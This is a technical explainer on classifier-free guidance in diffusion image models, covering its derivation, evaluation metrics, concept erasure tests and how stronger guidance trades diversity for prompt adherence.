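# Steering generative models away from concepts, and what guidance strength does to fidelity and diversity

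## How guidance works in diffusion models

Guidance is a technique for making a generative model follow its prompt more closely. It is used mainly in diffusion models, the neural networks behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen. These models turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. At every step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and another without it, and guidance exaggerates the difference between the two. Reversing the sign of that difference pushes pictures away from a concept, and developers use this to keep nudity, violence or a particular artist's style out of generated pictures. Stronger guidance tends to make pictures match the prompt better but also look more alike.

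### From noise to an image

A diffusion model learns from spoiled pictures. The training program takes a real image x, stored as a long list of numbers, and mixes it with random Gaussian noise ε:

z = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

The number α sets how much of the image remains in z, which looks like the original when α is near 1 and like static when α is near 0. A standard setup, described in Lu's (2026) textbook on generative models, has 1,000 noise levels between these ends. The network takes z and the noise level and outputs an estimate of the noise ε, called the noise prediction. Training reduces the squared error of that estimate. Earlier diffusion models estimated the clean image instead, with poor results. Noise is easier to predict because its statistics are the same at every level, whereas fine detail is very hard to recover from near-static.

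Subtracting the predicted noise from z and rescaling gives an estimate of the image x, by the formula above. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, computes this estimate, mixes it with slightly less noise than before, and repeats. It takes small steps because many different images are compatible with the same noise, and a network that minimises squared error would, in a single step, output something like their blurry average. Each small step narrows the possibilities. Some samplers add fresh random noise at every step. The DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model) sampler can omit the fresh noise and skip most of the noise levels, which makes sampling ten to a hundred times faster with the same trained network.

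The noise prediction has a second reading, and the theory of guidance depends on it. Imagine all possible noisy images as points on a landscape whose height is the logarithm of their probability. The score is the arrow at each point that shows the steepest way up: the gradient of the log-density, written ∇ log p(z). For a perfectly trained network,

score = −(noise prediction) / √(1 − α)

The minus sign is there because noise leads away from probable images, so removing it leads toward them. The division changes only the length of the vector. A diffusion model therefore never has to compute how probable an image is, only the direction in which probability increases from the current image.

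Developers make the output depend on a prompt by feeding the network a condition c, such as a class label or an encoded sentence, alongside z. The network's output is called the conditional prediction when it receives c and the unconditional prediction when it doesn't.

### From a classifier to no classifier

If the conditional prediction were perfect, sampling with it would already reproduce the images that go with a prompt, in their natural proportions. But users often prefer fewer odd results and a closer match to the prompt, even if the images are less varied. Older image generators let users make this trade by narrowing the range of random inputs. The obvious equivalents for diffusion models, such as scaling up the score or reducing the noise during sampling, produce blurry, low-quality images.

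In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol found an adjustable control that worked, called classifier guidance. They trained a separate network to recognise the class of a noisy image. At each sampling step, they added the gradient of this classifier's log-probability for the wanted class to the score. The classifier must work at every noise level, which rules out ordinary pre-trained classifiers, and it can only guide images towards classes on its own list of labels. Some of the improvement on classifier-based quality measures might also have been an artefact, because following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, in which small changes to an image fool a classifier.

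Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got rid of the extra network. Their starting point is Bayes' rule, which expresses the probability of a condition given an image through two distributions that a diffusion model already represents:

p(c|z) = p(z|c) · p(c) / p(z)

Take logarithms, then the gradient with respect to z. The term p(c) does not depend on z and drops out:

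∇ log p(c|z) = ∇ log p(z|c) − ∇ log p(z)

On the left stands the gradient that Dhariwal and Nichol needed a classifier for. On the right stands the conditional score minus the unconditional score. Classifier guidance with a scale w, applied to an unconditional model, uses the score ∇ log p(z) + w · ∇ log p(c|z). Putting the difference of scores in place of the classifier's gradient, and multiplying through by −√(1 − α) to turn scores back into noise predictions, gives classifier-free guidance:

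guided prediction = unconditional + w · (conditional − unconditional)

Lai, Song and colleagues derive the rule in this form in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025). They add that it also applies to networks that predict the score, the clean image or a velocity, because these quantities are linear functions of one another.

The p(c|z) in this derivation is an implicit classifier that follows from the two predictions without being trained itself. If an image is ten times as probable under the prompt "corgi" as under no prompt, the implicit classifier assigns "corgi" ten times its base-rate probability for that image. Ho and Salimans caution that real networks only estimate the two scores, and the difference between two such estimates need not be the gradient of any classifier. Bayes' rule therefore motivates the formula but does not establish what the sampler produces.

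One network can make both the conditional and unconditional predictions. Training replaces the condition with a blank token in a random share of examples, typically 10 to 20%, so the network learns to handle both cases. Each sampling step then needs two passes through the network. This method is still the standard sampler in text-to-image research, as the preliminaries of *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) show.

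Papers disagree about what to call the strength of guidance, and the disagreement causes real confusion. Here the guidance scale w always multiplies the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions, as in the formula above. A scale of 0 ignores the prompt, and a scale of 1 is plain conditional sampling with no guidance. The extra strength s = w − 1 counts only what goes beyond plain conditional sampling:

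guided prediction = conditional + s · (conditional − unconditional)

A scale of 7.5 therefore means s = 6.5. The sampler starts from the conditional prediction and moves away from the unconditional one by 6.5 times the difference between them. Ho and Salimans write s as w, so their setting of 0.3 is a scale of 1.3. Guidance nominally targets the tilted distribution p(x|c) · p(c|x)^s, where the extra strength s is the exponent on the implicit classifier.

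### One step in numbers

This example uses a single pixel whose brightness runs from −1 (black) to 1 (white). Its current noisy value is 0.6, at a noise level with α = 0.36, so √α = 0.6 and √(1 − α) = 0.8. At the next level, α = 0.64, so √α = 0.8 and √(1 − α) = 0.6. The network predicts noise of 0.5 without the prompt and 0.4 with it.

At a guidance scale of 7.5, the guided noise prediction is 0.5 + 7.5 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.25. The implied clean pixel is (0.6 − 0.8 × (−0.25)) / 0.6 = 1.33. A DDIM step without fresh noise then combines this value with the predicted noise, using the weights for the new noise level: 0.8 × 1.33 + 0.6 × (−0.25) = 0.92.

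| Scale w | Extra strength s | Guided noise prediction | Implied clean pixel | Pixel after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 7.5 | 6.5 | −0.25 | 1.33 | 0.92 |

The prompt on its own brightens the implied pixel by 0.13. A scale of 7.5 increases that change to 1.0, which extrapolates past both predictions to a brightness that no real pixel can have. This kind of overshoot is one plausible reason for the saturated colours that Ho and Salimans noticed in their strongly guided images. In the row with a negative scale, the change is reversed, and the pixel ends up darker than it would with no prompt.

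### How researchers measure the results

Guidance improves some qualities of a model's outputs while worsening others, so evaluating it requires at least three measurements. Adherence is how well an output matches its prompt or class, fidelity is how realistic individual outputs are, and diversity is how much of the range of valid outputs a model covers for the same prompt. Most studies approximate these with automatic scores, each of which misses something relevant to evaluating guidance.

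The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, is the most widely used metric. It passes real and generated images through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and keeps the network's internal features instead of its labels. It then fits a Gaussian distribution to each set of features and computes the distance between the two Gaussians, with lower distances being better. Because FID compares only means and covariances, visibly different sets of images can score as identical. Because it is a single number, a model that makes strange pictures can also score the same as one that makes repetitive pictures. The weight FID gives each fault depends on the real images in the comparison. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026), FID tracked realism more closely on collections of faces, and coverage more closely on varied collections such as ImageNet. FID can therefore worsen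 on varied data even when individual images improve.

Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, tested FID on a perfect generator, one that returns real photographs. Measured against the full ImageNet training set of 1.2 million images, 10,000 photographs from that set scored 4.13 and 50,000 scored 0.85. They conclude that a low FID is weak evidence that a model has learned the whole distribution, since under 1% of the data scores well. Because FID varies with the number of images, two values are comparable only if they are computed from the same number.

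The Inception Score uses the classifier's labels and no real images. It is high when the classifier is confident about each picture and the labels overall are spread evenly over the classes. It is the exponential of the average KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the labels predicted for one image and the labels predicted overall. Ho and Salimans point out that the score is designed to be higher for easily classified images, which guidance also produces. A model that memorised one perfect picture for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would reach the maximum of 1,000. The real photographs that Vashist and colleagues tested scored about 331, so beyond some point a higher Inception Score cannot mean greater realism.

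Precision and recall measure fidelity and diversity separately, whereas FID combines them in one score. The usual version draws a ball around every real image in feature space, reaching to its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside balls drawn the same way around generated images. The balls can be so large that precision doesn't fall when images are visibly distorted. When Vashist and colleagues added visible distortion to 5,000 photographs and compared them with the clean originals, precision stayed at 1.00 at every noise level. Precision also depends heavily on k. For one model, raising k from 1 to 3 increased precision from 0.52 to 0.78 on the same images. Vashist and colleagues propose Chamfer distance instead, which averages the distance from each generated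 image to its nearest real image, and from each real image to its nearest generated one.

Replacing one such score with another has not yet solved the problem. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) ran six pairs of fidelity and diversity metrics through simple artificial tests with known answers, such as dropping nine of ten clusters from the data, and every metric failed many of the tests. Comparing one model's scores at several guidance scales, with the features, k and sample size fixed, is probably safer than comparing figures across papers, though the metrics can still fail in the same ways.

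FID and recall also describe a whole collection, whereas the complaint about guidance is often that one prompt keeps giving the same picture. The Vendi score suits that case better. Friedman and Dieng, who introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), interpret it as the effective number of dissimilar items in a sample. The calculation starts from a table of similarities between all n images, with 1 for identical pairs and 0 for unrelated ones, and divides it by n. The eigenvalues λ of that table sum to 1, like probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

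Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The Vendi Score ranges from 1, when all the images are the same, to n, the number of images, when none resembles another. Four images made up of two identical pairs score 2. The score is computed without real images, so it doesn't measure quality, and a batch of unrelated failures would score very well. It also gives common items more weight than rare ones. A hundred images, of which 97 are identical and three are unlike any others, score only about 1.2 despite containing four distinct pictures. For this reason, *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers variants that give rare items more weight, and recommends pairing any of them with a measure of quality.

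The CLIP score is the common measure of prompt adherence. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared space. The score is the similarity between an image and a text in that space, often multiplied by 100. It is computed for one image at a time, so it doesn't penalize a model for returning the same good picture every time. Researchers also use the score to check that a concept is absent, but a score in the low twenties is not enough to establish whether it is. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) measured both CLIP similarity to the erased concept and how often a classifier detected it. One edited model had a higher CLIP score than another, 24.3 against 22.4, yet the classifier detected the concept in only 0.6% of its images, against 4.4% for the other.

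### Suppression and removal

A concept that is missing from a set of generated pictures may still be present in the model. Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an edited model might stop producing a concept. In avoidance, the edit redirects the prompt, but the knowledge needed to draw the concept stays in the weights. In removal, the edit makes the concept itself improbable, whatever the prompt. Both can produce the same harmless picture for the prompt "image of a dog", so further tests are needed to tell them apart.

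The claim that a concept is gone from a model can be weaker or stronger. The weakest version is that the concept does not appear under ordinary prompts, such as its name or a plain description. A stronger version is that it stays absent when the inputs or context change. Testers check this by searching for an unusual input that brings the concept back, giving the model a picture of the concept with a piece missing, or letting the unedited model begin an image and the edited one finish it. In Lu and colleagues' tests of one editing method, the erased concept appeared in 4.4% of images under ordinary prompts and in 71.2% after they searched for a text embedding (the numerical form in which a prompt reaches the network) that would bring it back.

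The strongest grade concerns how quickly a model relearns the concept. If a little retraining restores the concept much faster than a model that never learned it could acquire it, the first model had retained part of the concept. The comparison is necessary because any capable model can learn a new concept from enough examples.

Here, suppression means that the concept is absent under ordinary prompts but the model can still produce it under other conditions. Removal means that the concept's absence also meets the two stronger grades. A single reappearance refutes removal, but failing to find the concept is convincing evidence of removal only if the search was thorough.

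## Measured effects of a higher guidance scale

Generating many images at a series of guidance scales, with everything else fixed, shows the effect of guidance most clearly. Ho and Salimans did this in their 2022 paper with two models trained on ImageNet, one generating images of 64 × 64 pixels and the other 128 × 128. For each model, they raised the extra strength s from 0 to 4 and computed FID and the Inception Score from 50,000 images per setting.

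| Extra strength s | Scale w | FID, 64 × 64 | Inception Score, 64 × 64 | FID, 128 × 128 | Inception Score, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 21.03 | 225.5 | 15.93 | 377.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

A little guidance improves FID, which is best at s = 0.1 for the smaller images and s = 0.3 for the larger ones. FID then worsens steadily as s increases, and by s = 1 it is worse for both models than with no guidance. The paper's text describes FID as decreasing over this range, but the values in its tables rise. The Inception Score keeps rising to the end of the sweep.

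FID turns around because it compares the spread of the generated images with the spread of real ones. For a single feature, it reduces to a short formula:

FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose real images have a standard deviation of 1.0 in some feature, and the unguided model's images have 1.3 because some are malformed. If the means are equal, FID is 0.09. Guidance that removes the malformed images and lowers the standard deviation to 1.0 reduces FID to 0. If stronger guidance lowers it to 0.4, FID rises to 0.36, even if every remaining image looks fine. A shift in the mean would raise FID further.

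The same reasoning may explain why FID starts to worsen at different guidance scales for the two models. The 64 × 64 model already had an FID of 1.80 without guidance, so guidance had little to improve before the loss of diversity outweighed the gains.

The Inception Score has no turning point because its formula doesn't use real images. When an experimenter requests every class about equally often, the labels stay evenly spread, and the score rises whenever the classifier becomes more confident about individual pictures. Generating a hundred near-identical malamutes doesn't lower it. At s = 2 the larger model scored 377, already above the roughly 331 for Vashist and colleagues' real photographs, though the comparison is rough because the image sets differ.

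Later ImageNet models reach their best FID at similarly low scales. *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (Crowson, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the FID of a 256 × 256 model fell from 6.92 without guidance to 3.21 at a scale of about 1.3, while its Inception Score rose from 135.2 to 220.6. At 512 × 512, *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Bu, 2026) reports the lowest FID at w = 1.5 for one model (5.79) and w = 1.4 for another (5.27). Those FID values are not comparable with the others because they were computed from 10,000 images per setting, but the scales that gave the lowest FID probably are.

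Text-to-image models usually run at much higher scales. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (Li, Liu and Kawaguchi, 2026) used 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 7.0 for the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. Part of the gap comes from the harder task. *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models* (Ventura, Achilli and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the range of possible prompts is very large, conditional predictions are often weak and unguided images follow the prompt poorly. The rest of the gap may arise because someone who asks for a single picture can see whether it matches the request and looks good, but can't see which other pictures the higher scale has made unlikely.

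### Images from the same prompt

Researchers find out what happens to those other pictures by generating many images from one prompt and comparing them with each other. Ventura and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 20 images for each of 50 prompts at each guidance scale. They converted the images to features with CLIP and, separately, with DINOv2, an image network trained without captions or labels.

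The average features of a prompt's images moved further from the unguided average as the scale rose. Ventura and colleagues interpret this as better separation between prompts, although a shared change in colour or style would also move the average.

They measured diversity with the participation ratio. Its calculation starts with a principal component analysis, which finds the independent directions in which the 20 images differ and the variance λ along each direction. The ratio is then

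participation ratio = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

The participation ratio is roughly the number of directions that carry a substantial share of the variation. Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4. Variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 144/84, or about 1.7, because one direction dominates. The ratio fell as the guidance scale rose, with both sets of features. Halving every variance would leave the ratio unchanged, so the fall means that the images differed in fewer ways, not just by smaller amounts. Ventura and colleagues also derive a loss of variety for idealised data with exact scores, so network errors cannot be the only cause.

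Guidance changes the distribution of generated images even at low scales. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (CFG means classifier-free guidance), compared guided with unguided images of the same class or prompt using the kernel inception distance. This measure is related to FID and is zero when two sets of images come from the same distribution. Two separate sets of unguided images of one class scored about 0, while guided images scored between 2 and 19 at a scale of only 2. Between w = 1 and w = 5, the distance grew with every increase in the scale for all 100 ImageNet classes tested and for 28 of the 30 text prompts tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

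How fast variety disappears depends heavily on the prompt. Metzer and colleagues generated images with FLUX.2 Klein 4B, a recent text-to-image model, at scales from 1 to 13. Without guidance, the images for each prompt varied widely in layout, light, pose and style. At 6.25, a recommended scale for this model, every image of a corgi in space showed it on a bicycle in the same position with a galaxy behind it, and only the lighting and the bicycle itself varied. Pictures of houses still differed in building and framing at 13. Some variety seems to remain even under strong guidance. In tests on ImageNet, the Vendi score stopped falling at a level that differed by class, which Metzer and colleagues attribute to remaining variation in features such as pose and background.

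Li and colleagues generated four images for each of 500 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 at an ordinary guidance scale of 7.0. The average Vendi score was 1.80 out of a possible 4, whereas two pairs of identical images would score 2 if the pairs were unrelated. The four images were not necessarily near-duplicates. Their average pairwise similarity was 0.79, which is enough to produce a score of about 1.8, and pictures of one subject resemble each other to some degree even when their compositions differ. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 2.51 on the same kind of prompts at the slightly higher scale of 7.5, so the guidance scale alone is a poor predictor of how varied a model's images will be.

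The prompt also limits variety. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026), which proposes a method for diversifying images, groups prompts into four levels of complexity. Vendi scores for the unmodified model ranged from 2.05 to 1.51 across these levels. Measuring how much of the similarity comes from guidance therefore requires comparing the same prompt at different guidance scales.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the loss of variety in a small simulation, using a two-dimensional distribution they built with nine clusters, one of them dominant. When they drew 100 samples at a guidance scale of 7.5 using exact scores, the samples reached only five clusters. When they chose the starting noise differently and kept the same scale, the samples reached all nine. At least in this simple setting, guidance had made four clusters unlikely but still reachable.

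### Oversaturation

Strong guidance also distorts colour. In the single-pixel example above, a scale of 7.5 pushed the implied brightness past white. When many pixels overshoot, colours become garish and bright areas can lose detail.

Metzer and colleagues increased guidance on FLUX.2 Klein, a current model, while holding the starting noise fixed. The colours grew more saturated, most visibly in pictures of a yellow school bus. A modified form of guidance generally reduced the problem without weakening adherence to the prompt, so following the prompt does not inevitably cause oversaturation. On an older ImageNet model, strong guidance produced glowing hourglasses and purple-tinted zebras.

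Their most extreme case is the ImageNet class "hook", for which standard guidance at s = 6 drove 98% of the pixels towards white and returned a blank image. This class may be far from typical. The rest of their evidence on colour consists of sample images, which show that oversaturation happens but not how fast it grows with the scale.

### Adherence, image quality and diversity

With a higher guidance scale, images match the prompt more closely, individual images look better up to a point, and the model produces fewer kinds of image. These are three different effects, though people often describe them together as trading diversity for quality.

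A series of pictures for the class "football helmet" shows how these effects can appear as guidance gets stronger. Without guidance, the sample was a cluttered scene. Mild guidance produced a player wearing a helmet, which improved adherence to the class and arguably image quality. With much stronger guidance, the helmet filled the frame. This last picture is no more correct than the second, but it is closer to the most easily recognised view of a helmet. If other samples change in the same way, the variety of scenes is lost.

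A higher guidance scale does not always make images match the prompt more closely. Metzer and colleagues prompted FLUX.2 Klein for a zebra pulling a wooden sled at a scale of 9, and many of the images showed the zebra on the sled instead. Exaggerating the prompt's effect on the model's predictions may not help if the model poorly represents who is pulling what.

Common measures can mistake one effect for another:

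| Measure | What it is usually taken to show | What else can change it under guidance |
|---|---|---|
| FID | Overall quality | Better images and lower diversity push it in opposite directions and can cancel out |
| Inception Score | Quality | It rises when pictures become more typical of their class, even if they are all alike |
| CLIP score | Adherence | It can stay high while images become repetitive or garish |
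| Precision | Realism of single images | It can rise because unusual but valid images disappear |
| Recall | Diversity | It can fall because the style or colours move away from those of the reference images |
| Vendi score, participation ratio | Diversity | They can fall because malformed or off-prompt images disappear |
| Distance from unguided images | Damage done by guidance | It rises whether the images get better or worse |

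The last two rows matter most for claims that guidance destroys diversity. The Vendi score and participation ratio count invalid outputs as well as valid ones. If three of an unguided model's 20 "corgi" images contain no corgi, removing them lowers both scores, but the user loses nothing useful. Some of the decline at low scales may therefore be an improvement. This explanation is less convincing at high scales, where images of corgis in space share a single pose.

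Recall can mislead in the other direction, making weak guidance appear to reduce diversity, depending on the reference images. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) used a reference set generated at a guidance scale of 5, and both precision and recall peaked at that scale. At lower scales the scenes were more varied, but the images followed the prompt less closely and were of lower quality, so fewer of them resembled the reference set.

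Guidance methods with the same FID can still differ in how closely their images follow the prompt. Chen and colleagues tuned several forms of guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to an FID of about 21 and generated images from the same prompts and starting noise. The images differed in details specified in the prompts. Chen and colleagues therefore plot FID against CLIP score for text prompts, and against classification accuracy for ImageNet classes.

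An evaluation can use several scores and still not measure diversity. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) reports recall for its ImageNet models, but for text-to-image models it reports the CLIP score and three scores that predict which images people prefer. All four rate one image at a time, so none would detect a loss of diversity.

Diversity can increase with little loss of prompt adherence. When Li and colleagues restricted guidance to part of the sampling process on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the Vendi score, which measures diversity, rose by 12%, from 1.80 to 2.02, while the CLIP score, which measures adherence, fell by less than 1%, from 34.05 to 33.74. The two scales are not directly comparable, but full guidance evidently removed much variety that could have been kept while still matching the prompt.

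## The distribution that guidance aims at

Guidance reduces variety even with a perfect network, because it aims at a distribution that is usually narrower than the conditional one. This target is the tilted distribution, which reweights the conditional distribution by a power of the implicit classifier:

tilted p(x) = p(x|c) · p(c|x)^s / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At s = 0, the tilted distribution is the conditional distribution. As s grows, probability shifts toward images from which the prompt is easy to identify and away from images that could easily fit another prompt.

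A line of algebra connects this to the guidance formula. Put the noisy image z in place of x, take the logarithm, then the gradient. Z does not depend on z and drops out:

∇ log tilted p(z) = ∇ log p(z|c) + s · ∇ log p(c|z)

By Bayes' rule, the last gradient is the conditional score minus the unconditional score, so the right-hand side is the guidance formula with scores in place of noise predictions. The guided score at each noise level is therefore the score of the tilted distribution at that level, and the sampler never has to compute Z. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) writes the same target as p(x|c)^w · p(x)^(1−w), and *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) writes it as the conditional distribution times a power of the ratio p(x|c)/p(x). However, finished images need not follow the tilted distribution, because tilting the noisy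 distributions gives a different result from tilting the clean distribution and then adding noise.

### Why tilting narrows the output

Suppose a model's pictures for the prompt "corgi" are 50% close-up portraits, 30% park scenes with several dogs, and 20% beach scenes with a corgi in the distance. All are valid. The implicit classifier assigns portraits a probability of 0.9, meaning that nine in ten such pictures go with this prompt. It assigns park scenes 0.6 and beach scenes 0.3, because pictures like these often go with other prompts.

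At s = 2, the weights are 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405 for portraits, 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.108 for park scenes and 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018 for beach scenes. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.531, gives the new shares.

| Extra strength s | Portraits | Park scenes | Beach scenes | Gain in mean log p(c\|x), nats | KL cost, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.652 | 0.261 | 0.087 | 0.140 | 0.064 |
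| 2 | 0.763 | 0.203 | 0.034 | 0.222 | 0.183 |
| 6.5 | 0.958 | 0.041 | 0.0003 | 0.324 | 0.540 |

At s = 6.5, which corresponds to the common scale of 7.5, about three in 10,000 pictures are beach scenes. The model in this example is perfect, and the beach scenes are correct pictures of corgis. They become rare because the classifier value for portraits is three times the value for beach scenes, so tilting multiplies the ratio of portraits to beach scenes by 3^s, which is 9 at s = 2 and about 1,260 at s = 6.5.

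Metzer and colleagues found the same effect in a two-dimensional distribution whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. One cluster held 70% of a class and three smaller clusters shared the rest. Tilting reduced the smaller clusters' combined share from 30% to 8% at s = 1 and to 0.3% at s = 3.

This happens only when the implicit classifier assigns different values to valid images. If portraits, park scenes and beach scenes all had the value 0.9, tilting would leave their shares unchanged at any s. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) describes such a case, with two equal, widely separated clusters of data. Almost every point clearly belongs to one cluster, so the tilted distribution of clean data nearly matches the conditional one. Text prompts probably rarely divide images so cleanly.

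Tilting can also move a distribution without narrowing it. Suppose the conditional distribution is a bell curve centred at 0.5 and the unconditional one is a bell curve centred at −0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. By a formula that Metzer and colleagues derive for this case, s = 2 moves the conditional centre to 2.5 without changing the width. The outputs are as varied as before, but a typical one now lies four standard deviations from the original conditional centre.

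### Paying for adherence

The tilted distribution is nevertheless a sensible target because it departs as little as possible from the conditional distribution p(x|c) for a given gain in adherence. Metzer and colleagues define measures of both for any distribution q of images that a model might produce. The alignment gain is the increase in the mean of log p(c|x) over plain conditional sampling, and the perception cost is the KL divergence from q to p(x|c). In the corgi example, the alignment gain of 0.222 nats at s = 2 means that the geometric mean of p(c|x) rises from 0.64 to 0.80.

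Their theorem is that no distribution has a larger gain than the tilted one at the same cost. The proof is short. Taking the logarithm of the tilted distribution's definition gives

KL(q ‖ tilted) = cost(q) − s · (mean of log p(c|x) under q) + log Z

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Setting q to the tilted distribution therefore makes the left side zero. Subtracting that case from the general one removes log Z:

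cost(q) − cost(tilted) ≥ s · (gain(q) − gain(tilted))

If q costs no more than the tilted distribution, the left side is zero or negative, so q cannot have the larger gain.

An alternative to tilting is to discard the beach scenes and keep the portraits and park scenes in their original proportion. This moves the distribution 0.22 nats from the original and gains 0.19. Tilting at s = 2 moves it less, gains more, and still produces a beach scene about once in 30 pictures.

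The inequality is the Gibbs variational principle, a standard result that also applies to reward training with a KL penalty. In guidance, it limits every sampler and fine-tuned model, provided that the KL divergence is measured from the same conditional distribution.

The ideal frontier, as Metzer and colleagues call it, plots the cost of the tilted distribution against its gain for all values of s. Its slope at each point equals s, because a small increase in s raises the gain in proportion to the variance of log p(c|x) under the tilted distribution and raises the cost by s times as much. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the slope is therefore 6.5 for any prompt. Because s increases along the curve, the curve is convex, and each further nat of gain adds more cost than the one before. In the corgi example, the first 0.222 nats of gain add an average of 0.8 nats of cost per nat of gain, and the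 next 0.102 add about 3.5.

### Estimating the frontier from two predictions

Nobody can list all the pictures that a real model might produce, along with their probabilities. Metzer and colleagues instead calculate the frontier from the two predictions that guidance already uses. The squared distance between the two clean images that these predictions imply measures how much the prompt matters for a given noisy image z. They prove that this disagreement, added up over noise levels, determines the normalising constant:

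log Z(s) = ½ · s · (1 + s) · G(s)

Here Z(s) is the average of (p(z|c)/p(z))^s over plain conditional samples. The ratio differs from p(c|z) only by a constant factor, which cancels out of both gain and cost. G(s) is the mean squared disagreement under the tilted distribution, integrated over the signal-to-noise ratio α/(1 − α). The frontier then follows from log Z and its slope in s:

gain = slope at s − slope at 0

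cost = s · (slope at s) − log Z(s)

Ordinary guided sampling doesn't reach the tilted distribution, so it doesn't supply the averages in G(s). The researchers instead used Langevin dynamics, a kind of random walk. They added noise to real images of a class, held the noise level fixed, and repeatedly moved each image a small step along the guided score while adding a little fresh noise. The walk gradually settles into the distribution whose score it follows. For each ImageNet class they ran 64 walks of more than 1,200 steps at each of eight noise levels and a dozen or more values of s, which took about 20 hours on one graphics processor.

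The experiments stopped at α ≈ 0.1, where the noise outweighs the image by about three to one, because small prediction errors at lower noise levels would dominate the total. The main content of an image is only partly settled at this level. The implicit classifier picked the right one of ten ImageNet classes for 58% of held-out photographs, compared with 91% at its best noise level. Gain and cost in these experiments therefore reflect broad content and very little fine detail.

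The calculation assumes exact denoisers. At every noise level, both predictions must equal the true average of the clean images compatible with z, for one fixed conditional distribution and one fixed unconditional distribution. Trained networks only approximate this, and the approximation can't be checked directly for an image model. On simple distributions with known answers, well-trained networks that each made both predictions came within 0.01 nats of the results for exact denoisers, while networks stopped early in training overestimated the KL divergence by 44% or more. The image models in the frontier experiments also use one network for both predictions, but the comparison only covered distributions with at most 32 dimensions, so it offers limited reassurance about them.

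### How far ordinary guidance falls short

Metzer and colleagues estimated the frontier for ten ImageNet classes on DiT-XL/2, an older class-conditional model, for ten text prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and for two prompts on FLUX.2 Klein 4B. They placed ordinary guidance on the same plots by summing the disagreement between the two predictions along real sampling runs. Guidance fell short of the estimated frontier for every class and prompt.

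For the zebra class at s = 2, guided images diverge from the unguided distribution by at least 10.1 nats, while the tilted distribution with the same gain diverges by 3.9. At s = 4 the figures are at least 43 nats and 11. The guided figures are lower bounds because a sampling run can differ from an unguided run along the way and still end in an ordinary image, and the researchers subtracted an upper limit on that part of the divergence. For volcanoes, coral reefs and football helmets at s = 4, the gap left after this subtraction was too small to distinguish from zero, so the finished images in those classes may be closer to the frontier than the plotted curves suggest.

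They also measured how far the gain from ordinary guidance falls below the maximum attainable with the same accumulated disagreement. In four classes that they followed to a lower noise level, α ≈ 0.2, the loss was between 25% and 65% of the attainable gain. This comparison counts disagreement over the whole sampling run, so it may overstate the loss in the finished images. The estimates also have numerical errors, since doubling the number of sampling steps changed the accumulated disagreement for zebras by up to 8%. An error of that size could not explain accumulated disagreement more than twice the minimum, although errors in the network's predictions might account for some of the excess. Chen and colleagues independently found that, at a similar level of adherence, the tilted distribution also stays closer to the original data than the output of ordinary guidance does.

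The same change in the distribution improves adherence much more for some subjects than for others. With DiT-XL/2, alignment improved a lot for goldfish after a small change, but improved slowly for coral reefs however much the distribution changed. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, unusual prompts such as "a dog in space" gained more than "a dog" for the same change, possibly because their unguided pictures left more room for improvement. A single default guidance scale therefore improves adherence by quite different amounts from one prompt to the next.

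Changing the guidance rule can recover some of the shortfall. Adaptive projected guidance, which shrinks the part of the guidance step that points along the current image estimate, gained about 20% to 30% more than ordinary guidance at equal cost for three subjects on FLUX.2. The average improvement on six ImageNet classes was only about 5%, and the result for volcanoes was worse.

### What "perception cost" leaves out

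The name "perception cost" is somewhat misleading, because the measure compares guided images with the model's own unguided images for the same prompt, not with real photographs. If the beach scenes in the corgi example were malformed, removing them through guidance would have the same perception cost, even though the output would look better.

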